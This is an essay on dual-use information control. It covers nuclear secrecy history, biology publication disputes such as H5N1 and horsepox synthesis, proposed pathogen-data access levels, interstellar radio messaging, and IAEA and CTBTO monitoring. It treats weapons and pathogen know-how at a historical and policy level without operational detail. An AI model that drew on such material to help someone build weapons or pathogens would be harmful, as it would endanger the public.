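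The halt in publication was also a clue. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Red Army lieutenant who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he concluded Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend resuming research. In 1943 the army recalled him from the front after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

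Flerov's letter was probably not decisive by itself, since Soviet spies were already at work. In 1944 Boris Merkulov, the commissar for state security, wrote to Lavrenty Beria, the interior commissar, about continuing efforts to learn about the progress of uranium research abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov*, 1944). But Flerov could reach his conclusion without spies, using what he found in a library.

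How much a reader can infer from a gap in publication depends on how busy the field was. If journals normally carry one paper a year on a topic, there is about a 60 per cent chance of six months without one, so a reader learns almost nothing from the gap. If they normally carry one a month, the chance is about 1 in 400. A censor who wants to avoid Flerov's inference therefore has to start while a field is still quiet, or let through enough harmless papers to hide the gap. Breit's committee did release papers it thought innocuous, but a reader who knew the subject could still tell that the important ones were missing.

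### What a text leaves out

Physicists joining the American bomb project expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi told this story in an article about their research in The Independent. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

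MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded from the history of nuclear programmes and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to making the weapons. If designing stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argue, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them. Nobody can remove the physics from libraries, but the people who know how to use it retire and die. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

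An experiment at Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, gives reason to be less confident. In 1964 its managers wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could design a credible weapon from unclassified sources alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they picked three young physicists with doctorates for their ignorance of weapon design. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, the group had produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb.

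The result is strong evidence that secrecy had not protected the general design of a first-generation weapon. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the three never had to build the weapon. A design on paper does not supply the other things a country needs. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list, which includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and a place to build and test a device.

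Biology needs much less industry, so tacit knowledge matters more there as a barrier to misuse, and nobody knows how strong a barrier it is. According to the summary of a 2026 workshop at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, CGSR (2026), the near-total absence of biological weapons use "has no good explanation" and technical barriers seem low. The taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume, or other weapons may look more promising to attackers. If so, the lack of attacks is weak evidence about whether a stranger could make a published method work.

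AI may also be changing what less skilled people can do. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* says that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, though the author thinks they would still need physical supplies that a model cannot provide. A judgement made in 2010 that readers lacked the skill to exploit a paper may therefore need revisiting.

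### Weapon designs: the case that secrecy worked

Secrecy has worked best for the engineering details of nuclear weapons. Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have the weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but American law cut off cooperation in 1946, and Britain did not test its own bomb until October 1952. Even people who had worked on the American bomb needed years to build another when they could not see the drawings or talk to their former colleagues.

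American officials also chose carefully what to release. They published Smyth's account on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, partly so that scientists would know what they could discuss. It covered the physics and organisation of the project but left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and details of the bomb's construction. The government still withholds some of that information. However, the report confirmed that several ways of producing the bomb's fissile material had worked, which would have been useful to a rival with limited money.

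In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Its spies had obtained much of what the Smyth Report omitted. Secrecy about the design lasted about four years at most against a determined state with agents inside the project. It is hard to say how much longer the Soviet Union would have needed without its spies.

Controls on materials may also explain much of secrecy's apparent success. Every country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, visible plants. From outside, a country that has a design but neither material looks the same as a country that has no design. The small number of nuclear states is therefore poor evidence that designs are hard to obtain. It does show that secrecy can help alongside a physical barrier, as long as officials don't credit secrecy with the barrier's effect.

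The *Progressive* case showed how hard it is for a government to defend a secret in court. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had assembled from open sources and interviews. American law treated such information as secret from the moment anybody thought of it, and on 9 March a federal judge temporarily barred publication. He extended the ban later that month, reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation.

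The government could hardly argue that the article was dangerous without implying that it was largely right, something Morland could not have proved himself. Meanwhile, others reached much the same conclusions. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter with similar ideas by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, saying the letter had made it pointless, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue.

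The court kept Morland's article out of print for about six months. There is no public evidence that this delayed any country's hydrogen bomb, or that the article later sped one up. Because the article explained a principle and left out the engineering, the case is a poor test of whether secrecy protects designs, but a good test of whether a court can keep an idea secret when several outsiders are close to working it out.

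Recalling printed pages hasn't worked much better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian journal printed documents from the Soviet bomb project, and officials tried to stop the issue. Accounts collected by Nuclear Weapon Archive disagree about whether anyone received it. One participant says that 200 to 300 copies went out and were then rounded up, while another says none went out. Either way, Russian newspapers and Western historians later quoted from the documents. Two of the books that drew on them left out the most sensitive material, so individual authors held back something that the recall had not.

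### Four decisions in biology

A biologist who holds back a paper usually has fewer allies than Breit had, because without a war colleagues have less reason to agree, and the same result may help to make vaccines. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind looks into suspicious use of its AI models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed for a bioweapon is also needed for an antidote or a vaccine.

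Scientists in Canberra were looking for a way to control mouse plagues by making the animals infertile when they found that an altered mousepox virus killed many vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the worry was that somebody would alter smallpox in the same way. Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues debated whether to publish, then did so in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. Two years later an American team reported that it had made a deadlier strain to test treatments. Nobody is known to have used the work for harm. Because the Canberra team withheld nothing, the case shows only how quickly other laboratories can build on such a result.

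The H5N1 papers are a better test. H5N1 is a bird flu that has often killed the people it infects but does not spread easily between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

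Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta that September, so the board could only try to protect the data. Scientists who watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds needed the missing details, but officials had no workable way to send them only to the right people. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. On 30 March, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June.

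The board's request delayed the papers by between four and six months. Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted a year. The request and the pause certainly delayed scientists, but nobody can tell whether they delayed an attacker, because an attacker who gives up for lack of a paper leaves no trace. The board's difficulty was real and would return in any scheme that promises to publish a redacted version and share the rest with people who need it, so someone has to build the channel for sharing before a dispute begins.

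In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told a World Health Organization committee that his team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Reporters made this public in July 2017, and the paper came out in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018 after two other journals turned it down. Evans and the company that funded him wanted a better smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper showed a way to make smallpox itself.

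The journals that rejected the paper delayed the release of the details, but news reports had already shown that the work could be done. The committee noted in its report that the work had not needed exceptional skill, money or time. If so, the need for tacit knowledge would do little to stop others from repeating it. But Evans had worked on poxviruses for decades, and what seems routine in his laboratory might defeat a newcomer.

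In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The group put the technical reasoning in a separate 299-page report, said that the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least ten years away, and urged funders not to support work aimed at building them.

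A public warning of this kind is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it points to a danger that few people had considered. But some chemists already regarded mirror cells as an interesting goal, and a private warning would not have reached everyone who might pursue them. The long lead time also made openness less risky, since no reader could make mirror cells soon and funders had years to respond. That argument would fail for a method that a small group could use next month.

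### Restricting data before they are public

Recent proposals move the decision earlier, to when a laboratory creates data. Some developers of AI models trained on biological sequences have tried to make them safer by leaving out data on dangerous viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that this made one model, Evo 2, worse at tasks involving viruses that infect people. However, its performance improved when some of the same researchers trained it further on sequences from such viruses. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model as long as the data are public.

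They therefore propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. At level 1, which includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals or people, a database would log who downloads what and limit how much they can download. Higher levels cover data that link a virus's makeup to properties such as how easily it spreads, and users would have to prove their identity or get approval for a particular use. At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check what left it. Models trained there on the most hazardous data could not leave as raw weights.

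An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government grantees. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be separate from the agencies that fund the research, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They point out that privacy committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to handle a request, and that their refusals are hard to challenge.

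The proposal sensibly applies only to newly created data, since high-risk data already on the open web "can't be recalled", according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The genome of the 1918 virus, for example, would remain public. It is unclear whether restricting only new data would protect enough. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data on how viruses behave matter most for dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can generally manage without the restricted kind of data, the levels would inconvenience researchers without protecting much. The scheme also needs other countries to adopt similar rules, since a laboratory abroad could publish equivalent results.

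Other proposals would control other points of access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would sort AI tools by risk and check that users are legitimate before giving them access. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly to make access easier, because American biological data are scattered across incompatible systems and researchers struggle to use them. A single gateway could serve both purposes, though officials would have to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

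The conflict would be sharpest during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, when laboratories around the world needed viral data immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but access may matter most before then. The exception may also miss related viruses, which matters because vaccine designers in 2020 drew heavily on earlier research on other coronaviruses. Extending it to close relatives and applying it automatically when a laboratory reports an unexplained cluster of cases would solve most of these problems, but a false alarm would then permanently release some sensitive data.

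## Judging a radio message sent to other stars

A radio message can't be stopped once it is sent, but anyone can work out where it is, whereas someone who leaks a file soon loses track of it. According to *On this day in space! Nov. 16, 1974*, the message astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope on 16 November 1974 is now about 52 light years away and has 24,948 light years to go before it reaches M13.

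Nothing can overtake a radio signal, so a retraction sent an hour after a message would reach every listener an hour after the message did. The sender can only add to what is already on its way, and the second signal might alert a listener who missed the first. Cutting a transmission short helps only a little. The Arecibo message took 168 seconds to send, and by the end its first part was already 50 million kilometres away.

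Nobody can learn anything from a message until it arrives, so its travel time delays any harm. A message to M13 takes 25,000 years to arrive, and people could use that time to prepare for whatever a listener might do. A message to a star 12 light years away arrives in 12 years, and a reply or anything else would take at least another 12 years to come back.

### How a dish concentrates its power

A transmitter without a dish spreads its power in all directions. At twice the distance, the same power covers four times the area, so a listener receives a quarter as much. A dish sends most of the power into a narrow cone. The signal weakens with distance at the same rate, but it is far stronger for anyone inside the cone.

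Engineers describe this brightness by the effective isotropic radiated power (EIRP), the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it radiated in all directions. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, give the formulas:

EIRP = P × G, and G = 4πεA/λ²

P is the transmitter's power, and G is the gain, or how many times brighter the dish makes the signal along its beam. A is the dish's area, λ is the wavelength, and ε is the dish's efficiency, a fraction below one.

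The Arecibo dish was 305 metres across and sent the message at 2,380 megahertz, a wavelength of 12.6 centimetres. A perfect dish of that size would have a gain of about 58 million at that wavelength. Universe Today gives the transmitter's power as 450 kilowatts, and the SETI Institute, a Californian organisation that searches for signals from other civilisations, gives the EIRP as 20 trillion watts. These figures are consistent if the gain was about 44 million, three quarters of the ideal. Universe Today gives the EIRP as 20 gigawatts, which is a thousand times lower and would fit a dish about ten metres across.

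The message took little energy to send, although its effective power of twenty trillion watts is more than five times the average output of all the world's power stations. The transmitter radiated 450 kilowatts for the 168 seconds needed to send 1,679 bits at ten bits a second, which comes to 21 kilowatt-hours. Some accounts give the transmitter's power as a megawatt, which would raise the total to 47 kilowatt-hours, still less than the battery of a typical new electric car holds. The transmitter would have drawn rather more energy from the grid than it radiated, because some of the electricity turns into heat.

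An outsider would have had great trouble noticing the Arecibo message. With a gain of 44 million, the beam was about a thirtieth of a degree wide, or a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Near the ground it was as wide as the dish, and a satellite in low orbit would have crossed it in about a twenty-fifth of a second. Some power scatters sideways from any dish, so a receiver on a nearby hill might have shown that the transmitter was on. But Arecibo also used radar to study planets and asteroids, and *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2012) estimates that it transmitted for about 2 per cent of the year. Only someone in the control room could have known in time that this transmission was a message.

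### How far the message can carry

The SETI Institute also says that a telescope like Arecibo could detect the 1974 message almost anywhere in the galaxy, which greatly overstates its range. Range depends heavily on bandwidth, the spread of frequencies a signal occupies, because a wider signal is received with more noise. In a table by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, which assumes a listener with a square kilometre of antennas, Arecibo's transmitter has a range of 200,000 light years when it sends a tone a tenth of a hertz wide, but only 4.5 light years when it sends a signal 20 megahertz wide.

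*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) gives Arecibo's transmitter a range of 12,000 light years. This assumes a tone a hundredth of a hertz wide, an hour of listening, and a receiver like the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope now under construction. The 1974 message was about ten hertz wide and lasted under three minutes. With those values, the paper's formula gives a range of about 1,000 light years. Astronomers in M13 would need an instrument roughly 600 times as sensitive to detect the signal, and an even more sensitive one to read it.

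The senders did not expect much from the message. Donald Campbell, a Cornell astronomer, called it "strictly a symbolic event" (Hindustan Times, *Over 50 years ago today, US tried to communicate with extraterrestrials*). Its practical purpose was to test a new transmitter. *Humanity's 1st intentional signal to space 52 years ago* (Byrd, 2026) explains that the astronomers picked M13 because it is a large collection of stars and was in the sky at the time of the ceremony. Harold Craft, the telescope's director at the time, recalled that many people nevertheless took the message seriously and worried about hostile aliens. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, asked the International Astronomical Union to oppose any further attempts.

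### Who has transmitted since, and with whose permission

| Year | Message | Whose antenna | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Message to Altair | Stanford's radio dish, California | Altair, 17 light years |
| 1999, 2003 | Cosmic Call 1 and 2 | Evpatoria, Crimea, then run by Ukraine's space agency | Several stars, 32 to 69 light years |
| 2001 | Teen Age Message | Evpatoria | Six nearby Sun-like stars |
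| 2008 | *Across the Universe*, a Beatles song | NASA | Polaris, more than 400 light years |
| 2008 | A Message From Earth | Evpatoria | Gliese 581, 20 light years |
| 2017, 2018 | Sónar Calling | EISCAT, a European research radar in Norway | Luyten's Star, 12 light years |
| 2025 | *The Blue Danube* | European Space Agency | Towards the Voyager 1 probe, with no star as its target |

In each case, the decisive permission came from whoever ran the antenna. Haqq-Misra and colleagues wrote in 2012 that no message had yet been sent after significant international consultation, and the same seems true of those sent since. The organisers mostly wanted publicity or public involvement. According to Universe Today, the Altair message marked the fifteenth anniversary of a Japanese comics magazine, and the Cosmic Calls were set up by Team Encounter, a Texas startup that later went bankrupt. A Barcelona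 music festival organised Sónar Calling.

The company that started the Cosmic Calls will probably be long forgotten before the messages can have any consequences. The nearest target star is 32 light years away, so no reply could arrive before 2067. A reply to a separate message, sent to Altair, has been possible since 2017. The Japanese space agency listened for an hour in August 2023 and heard nothing. This is only weak evidence against a reply, which could have arrived at any time in the previous six years or may still be on its way.

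### Who could transmit

Few antennas can send a strong signal to the stars, and nearly all of them belong to governments or large research bodies. The best documented are those of NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft from California, Spain and Australia. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) count one 70-metre dish at each site and eleven 34-metre dishes across the three sites in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*. The dishes usually transmit at up to 20 kilowatts, and some can now reach 80. Sheikh and colleagues note that the largest can transmit 400 kilowatts at lower frequencies.

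A 70-metre dish sending 20 kilowatts has an EIRP of about 0.4 trillion watts at the frequency the network uses most. Billingham and Benford put the Cosmic Call of 1999 at about one trillion. An ordinary command to a spacecraft near Mars is about 40% as bright as one of the best-known interstellar messages, and the same engineers could send either. The main difference is where the dish points. Fan and colleagues took the targets and times of twenty years of transmissions from NASA's published schedules, so an outsider can at least see which spacecraft each session was meant for.

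Other space agencies, including Russia's and China's, have large dishes, and the list changes. The Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020. Evpatoria, which sent more messages than any other site, has been under Russian control since 2014, so a promise Ukraine's space agency had made about it would no longer bind anyone. Private customers can also rent a commercial antenna. Lone Signal, a company that sent messages from the public, used a 10-kilowatt transmitter with a wide signal. Haqq-Misra and colleagues give it a range of 1.5 light years, less than half the distance to the nearest star.

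Building a stronger transmitter is expensive. Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon detectable at 1,000 light years would cost 6.8 billion dollars if it transmitted continuously, or 1.2 billion if it sent short pulses. A company could spend that much, but it could hardly do so unnoticed. Aiming at nearer stars is cheaper. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that transmitting to stars within 50 light years for a century would cost several million dollars with a dedicated narrow-band transmitter. They expect that wealthy individuals or corporations may end up deciding whether to transmit on a large scale.

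### The case for sending and the case against

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) consists almost entirely of listening. Alexander Zaitsev, the Russian radio engineer who organised the Evpatoria messages, saw a paradox in this, because if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2006), he described the choice as a Hamlet-like question, "To send or not to send?", and proposed an institute to study such messaging (METI), including its dangers.

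Douglas Vakoch, who heads METI International, makes a more scientific argument, which *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) reports. He holds that sending a message can test whether a signal will bring a reply, and that researchers should try more than one strategy after so many years of hearing nothing. He also argues that people who object to sending messages suffer from various psychological biases. The test would be slow and ambiguous, though. Silence from a star 50 light years away, a century after a message, could mean that nobody lives there, that its inhabitants missed the message, or that they preferred not to answer.

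Billingham and Benford answer that listening has hardly begun, citing the astronomer Jill Tarter's comparison of the search so far to 1.6 cups of water from the world's oceans. They write that the Square Kilometre Array could search the whole galaxy for other civilisations' beacons for roughly the price of one beacon with a range of 1,000 light years. They also expect most other civilisations to be much older than ours, and so better able to pay for transmitting. This weakens Zaitsev's paradox but does not remove it, because older civilisations may have reasoned the same way and kept quiet.

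Opponents of transmitting are mainly concerned about risk. Stephen Hawking warned that contact between peoples on Earth often ended in disaster for the less technologically advanced side, and they agree that nobody can say the risk of transmitting is zero. They want a moratorium until an international discussion reaches a consensus. In February 2015 more than twenty scientists and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, published a similar statement calling for a worldwide discussion before any further transmissions. They objected to a few people with access to powerful equipment deciding for everybody, a worry that resembles the unilateralist's curse. John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, argued in 2016 that it was time for regulation. Some opponents have called messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) "reckless endangerment of all mankind".

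Opponents weaken their case by also saying that no one will detect or decode the messages, which would make them harmless as well as useless. Calculations by two opponents, Billingham and Benford, show how both complaints can be partly true, because a signal too faint to read can still show a hostile listener where to look. A civilisation with a dish like Evpatoria's could read the slow part of the 1999 Cosmic Call only within 3 light years, and one with a receiver on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array only within 19, which is closer than any of the target stars. If they instead added up the signal's energy over four hours, they would lose the content but could detect the signal from 108 and 648 light years away.

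### Putting the dispute into a formula

Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried to set out what the answer depends on. In slightly simplified letters, the value of sending a message is

U = p × M × Λ + B − C

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the message, and M is the average effect on humanity of what they then do, positive if helpful and negative if harmful. Λ is 1 if civilisations last long enough for a signal to travel between them and 0 if they don't. B is whatever good the project does without any reply, such as teaching schoolchildren astronomy, and C is the cost.

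The chance of detection can be estimated as p = (V/V_g) × N × f, where V is the volume of space where the signal could be detected, V_g is the volume of the galaxy, N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and f is the share of them with suitable telescopes running. Senders control only V. With the same dish and bandwidth, quadrupling the power doubles the range, which multiplies V by eight.

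They quote estimates of N from 1, which means that we are alone, to 10,000. Even at 10,000, only about one star in ten million would have a civilisation, and the nearest would be about 2,500 light years away. That is reassuring about the messages sent so far, which mostly went to stars within 70 light years. But this assumes that civilisations stay at home. Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that one civilisation that had settled many star systems would be more likely to notice us than several that had not.

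Haqq-Misra and colleagues don't estimate M, because nobody has ever observed another civilisation. They conclude that faint, short messages do no harm and have some educational value, so people should go on sending them, but that the formula gives no answer for powerful ones. Lone Signal paid for this research and asked for its transmitter to be included. The conclusion suits the sponsor, although the researchers declare that their work was independent, and readers can check the calculation for Lone Signal because it depends on published physics.

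*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) goes further and argues that whether contact would bring net benefit or net harm is undecidable. It compares the question to the halting problem in computer science, where no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. If this is right, it undercuts the case for a moratorium lasting until scientists know enough, because that day might never come. But even if no general method can settle the question, particular discoveries could still shift the odds, and astronomers might soon learn how common life is on nearby planets. The signatories of 2015 also wanted a delay so that more people could have a say, a reason that doesn't depend on new knowledge.

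### Whether Earth has already given itself away

Defenders of METI often reply that it is too late to hide because a century of broadcasting has already revealed our presence to any neighbours, so one more message would change nothing. The strength of this argument depends on which of Earth's signals a distant listener could detect.

Everyday radio signals are faint. Powerful television transmitters used to dominate Earth's radio leakage, but *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) notes that cable and the internet have ended that. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that today's mobile networks could be detected up to 4 light years away, just short of the nearest star. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that a listener with a square kilometre of antennas could detect the narrow carrier wave of a single television station from about 50 light years away.

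Transmissions to spacecraft can be detected from further away. Fan and colleagues calculate that a telescope like the one at Green Bank in West Virginia, one of the largest on Earth, could detect a typical command from a 70-metre dish at about 23 light years. Sheikh and colleagues give a range of 65 light years for the Deep Space Network, but this seems to be based on an error. Their EIRP for the network's strongest transmitter, 965 megawatts, is about a thousand times less than a 70-metre dish would produce with 400 kilowatts. Correcting it would raise their range about thirtyfold. Even so, Fan and colleagues' range is much shorter, mainly because they assume a signal 1,000 hertz wide instead of an extremely narrow tone.

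The strongest signals are from planetary radar, which has the range of 12,000 light years mentioned earlier. People have been sending radar signals only since about 1960, so none has travelled that far yet. Those already sent will keep going, and no later decision about METI can affect them.

But a listener has to be in the right place at the right time. Over twenty years the Deep Space Network's beams covered about 15 per cent of the sky, mostly near the plane in which the planets orbit. Fan and colleagues calculate that an observer watching when Earth and Mars lined up from their position would have had a 77 per cent chance of detecting a transmission, compared with roughly two in a million for a random observer at a random time.

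The leakage argument therefore works well for weak messages. Lone Signal's broadcasts added nothing to what was already going out, so someone ruling on a similar project could reasonably allow it. The argument works badly for a strong, narrow signal aimed repeatedly at one star. Radar beams pass over a given star by accident and may never return to it. Billingham and Benford note that astronomers believe a signal only when they see it repeat, so a repeated message could convince listeners who would dismiss a single burst of radar as interference. Judging a proposed transmission requires knowing its EIRP, bandwidth, length and number of repeats, and what the target star has already received from Earth.

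Defenders add that aliens could find life here without a message by studying the light that Earth reflects, since its atmosphere has contained oxygen for over two billion years. The oxygen would reveal life, but not a civilization that uses radio. Sheikh and colleagues found that planetary radar can be detected from a thousand times further away than any of Earth's technological traces outside the radio band.

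The leakage argument also creates a problem for the people who use it. If other civilisations already know about us, a message gives them no new information, so the reason to send one has to be that they are waiting for an invitation. Vakoch takes seriously the possibility that others will stay silent until somebody calls them. In that case the message might change what they do, and its senders can't also say that it makes no difference.

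### What the protocols cover

The existing rules come from the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organisation founded in 1960. In 1989 it adopted a declaration on what scientists should do after detecting a signal (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025, *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*). Its SETI committee drafted a second one, on sending messages, in 1995, and both went to the United Nations committee on outer space in 2000. The United Nations did not turn either into a treaty. The academy shortened the first declaration in 2010 and replaced it this year.

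The new text is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026). Under its seventh principle, researchers who have confirmed a detection should cooperate with consultations through the United Nations and other representative bodies on whether to reply, and "no reply should be sent" until those consultations finish. The declaration leaves the consultation procedure to a separate agreement that nobody has written yet. According to a footnote, it doesn't address messages sent before any confirmed detection, which is the kind everyone in the table sent.

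Billingham and Benford had pointed to this gap in 2011. They wrote that no one seemed to oppose consulting before a reply, so it was surely even more important to consult before transmitting to listeners we know nothing about. Their argument is persuasive about the danger, but a rule for first messages would be harder to apply. A reply would be a single event with the whole world watching, whereas someone would have to apply a rule for first messages every week and separate them from radar, spacecraft commands and publicity stunts.

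Even for replies, the declaration is backed only by the reputation of the people who wrote it. Garrett and colleagues write that the drafters decided against having institutions sign it and treated it as the collective responsibility of SETI researchers. The clause on replies was the most disputed part. A draft of October 2024 had stronger wording than the 2010 version, a draft of August 2025 had milder wording, and in September the drafters restored the instruction to send no reply. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said in its press release that the process had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. According to Garrett and colleagues, the drafters invited over 350 people to comment on the August version, but thirty filled in the main form.

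None of this binds a festival organiser, a comics magazine or a space agency's publicity office. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think that nobody could enforce a ban on all transmissions into space. That is surely right for weak transmissions, which look like ordinary radio traffic. A ban on strong ones would be easier to enforce, because only a few organisations run dishes that can send them and national regulators already license transmitters, although the licences deal with frequencies and interference with other users. A government could require its own agencies, and companies licensed to transmit above a chosen EIRP, to get approval before aiming at anything other than a spacecraft or a body in the solar system. This would not affect asteroid radar or spacecraft operations. The rule would cover only the governments that adopted it, and someone would still have to detect violations.

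## Estimating what a monitor could see before the act

Any rule against releasing a radio message, a file or a finding needs somebody who can notice that a person is about to break it. Governments have much experience of this with nuclear weapons, where inspectors and sensors look for physical signs. Understanding why this works makes it easier to estimate how much a monitor could see of an upload or a transmission.

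### Counting uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are diverting civilian uranium or plutonium to make them. Most of the work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator declares how much material it holds, receives and ships, and inspectors take measurements to check these figures. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved the material between inspections.

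The inspectors' basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, about the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium.

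Inspectors also need to know how quickly a country could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days if the country starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time for transport and final assembly.

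The IAEA times its inspections accordingly. The 2001 edition of its glossary set goals of detecting a sudden diversion within one month for fresh weapons-usable material, three months for the same material inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Turning metal into weapon parts takes seven to ten days, so even in nuclear inspection, a monthly check could come after a country had already made the parts.

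A slow process gives inspectors several chances to notice it. The 2001 glossary uses 20 per cent for a low probability of detection. Suppose a forbidden activity lasts a year and each monthly visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of the twelve visits reveals it is 93 per cent. If the activity lasts an afternoon, inspectors have one chance at most.

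But inspectors have to know where to go. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), the IAEA uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. Its inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites for years. In 1992 the agency's board approved a rule that countries must submit preliminary designs for a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrives. In 1995 the board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that a country's declarations are complete as well as correct.

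### Listening for explosions

Governments rely on a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear tests. The network is run by the CTBTO, the organisation set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes the full plan of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Of the stations, 170 record shock waves in the ground, 11 monitor the sea for explosions, and 60 pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can be used to distinguish a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a chemical blast. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests and the 2020 explosion that wrecked the port of Beirut.

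Small explosions are harder to identify. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and one of them put its seismic magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that morning, 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify nuclear explosions only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima explosion, and the two events were so far below that level that nobody could determine their cause from these data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

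The signal was faint, and China denied the accusation. Inspectors can visit a suspected site only once the treaty is in force, which still requires nine ratifications. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, adds that the time since the alleged test makes the matter harder to settle.

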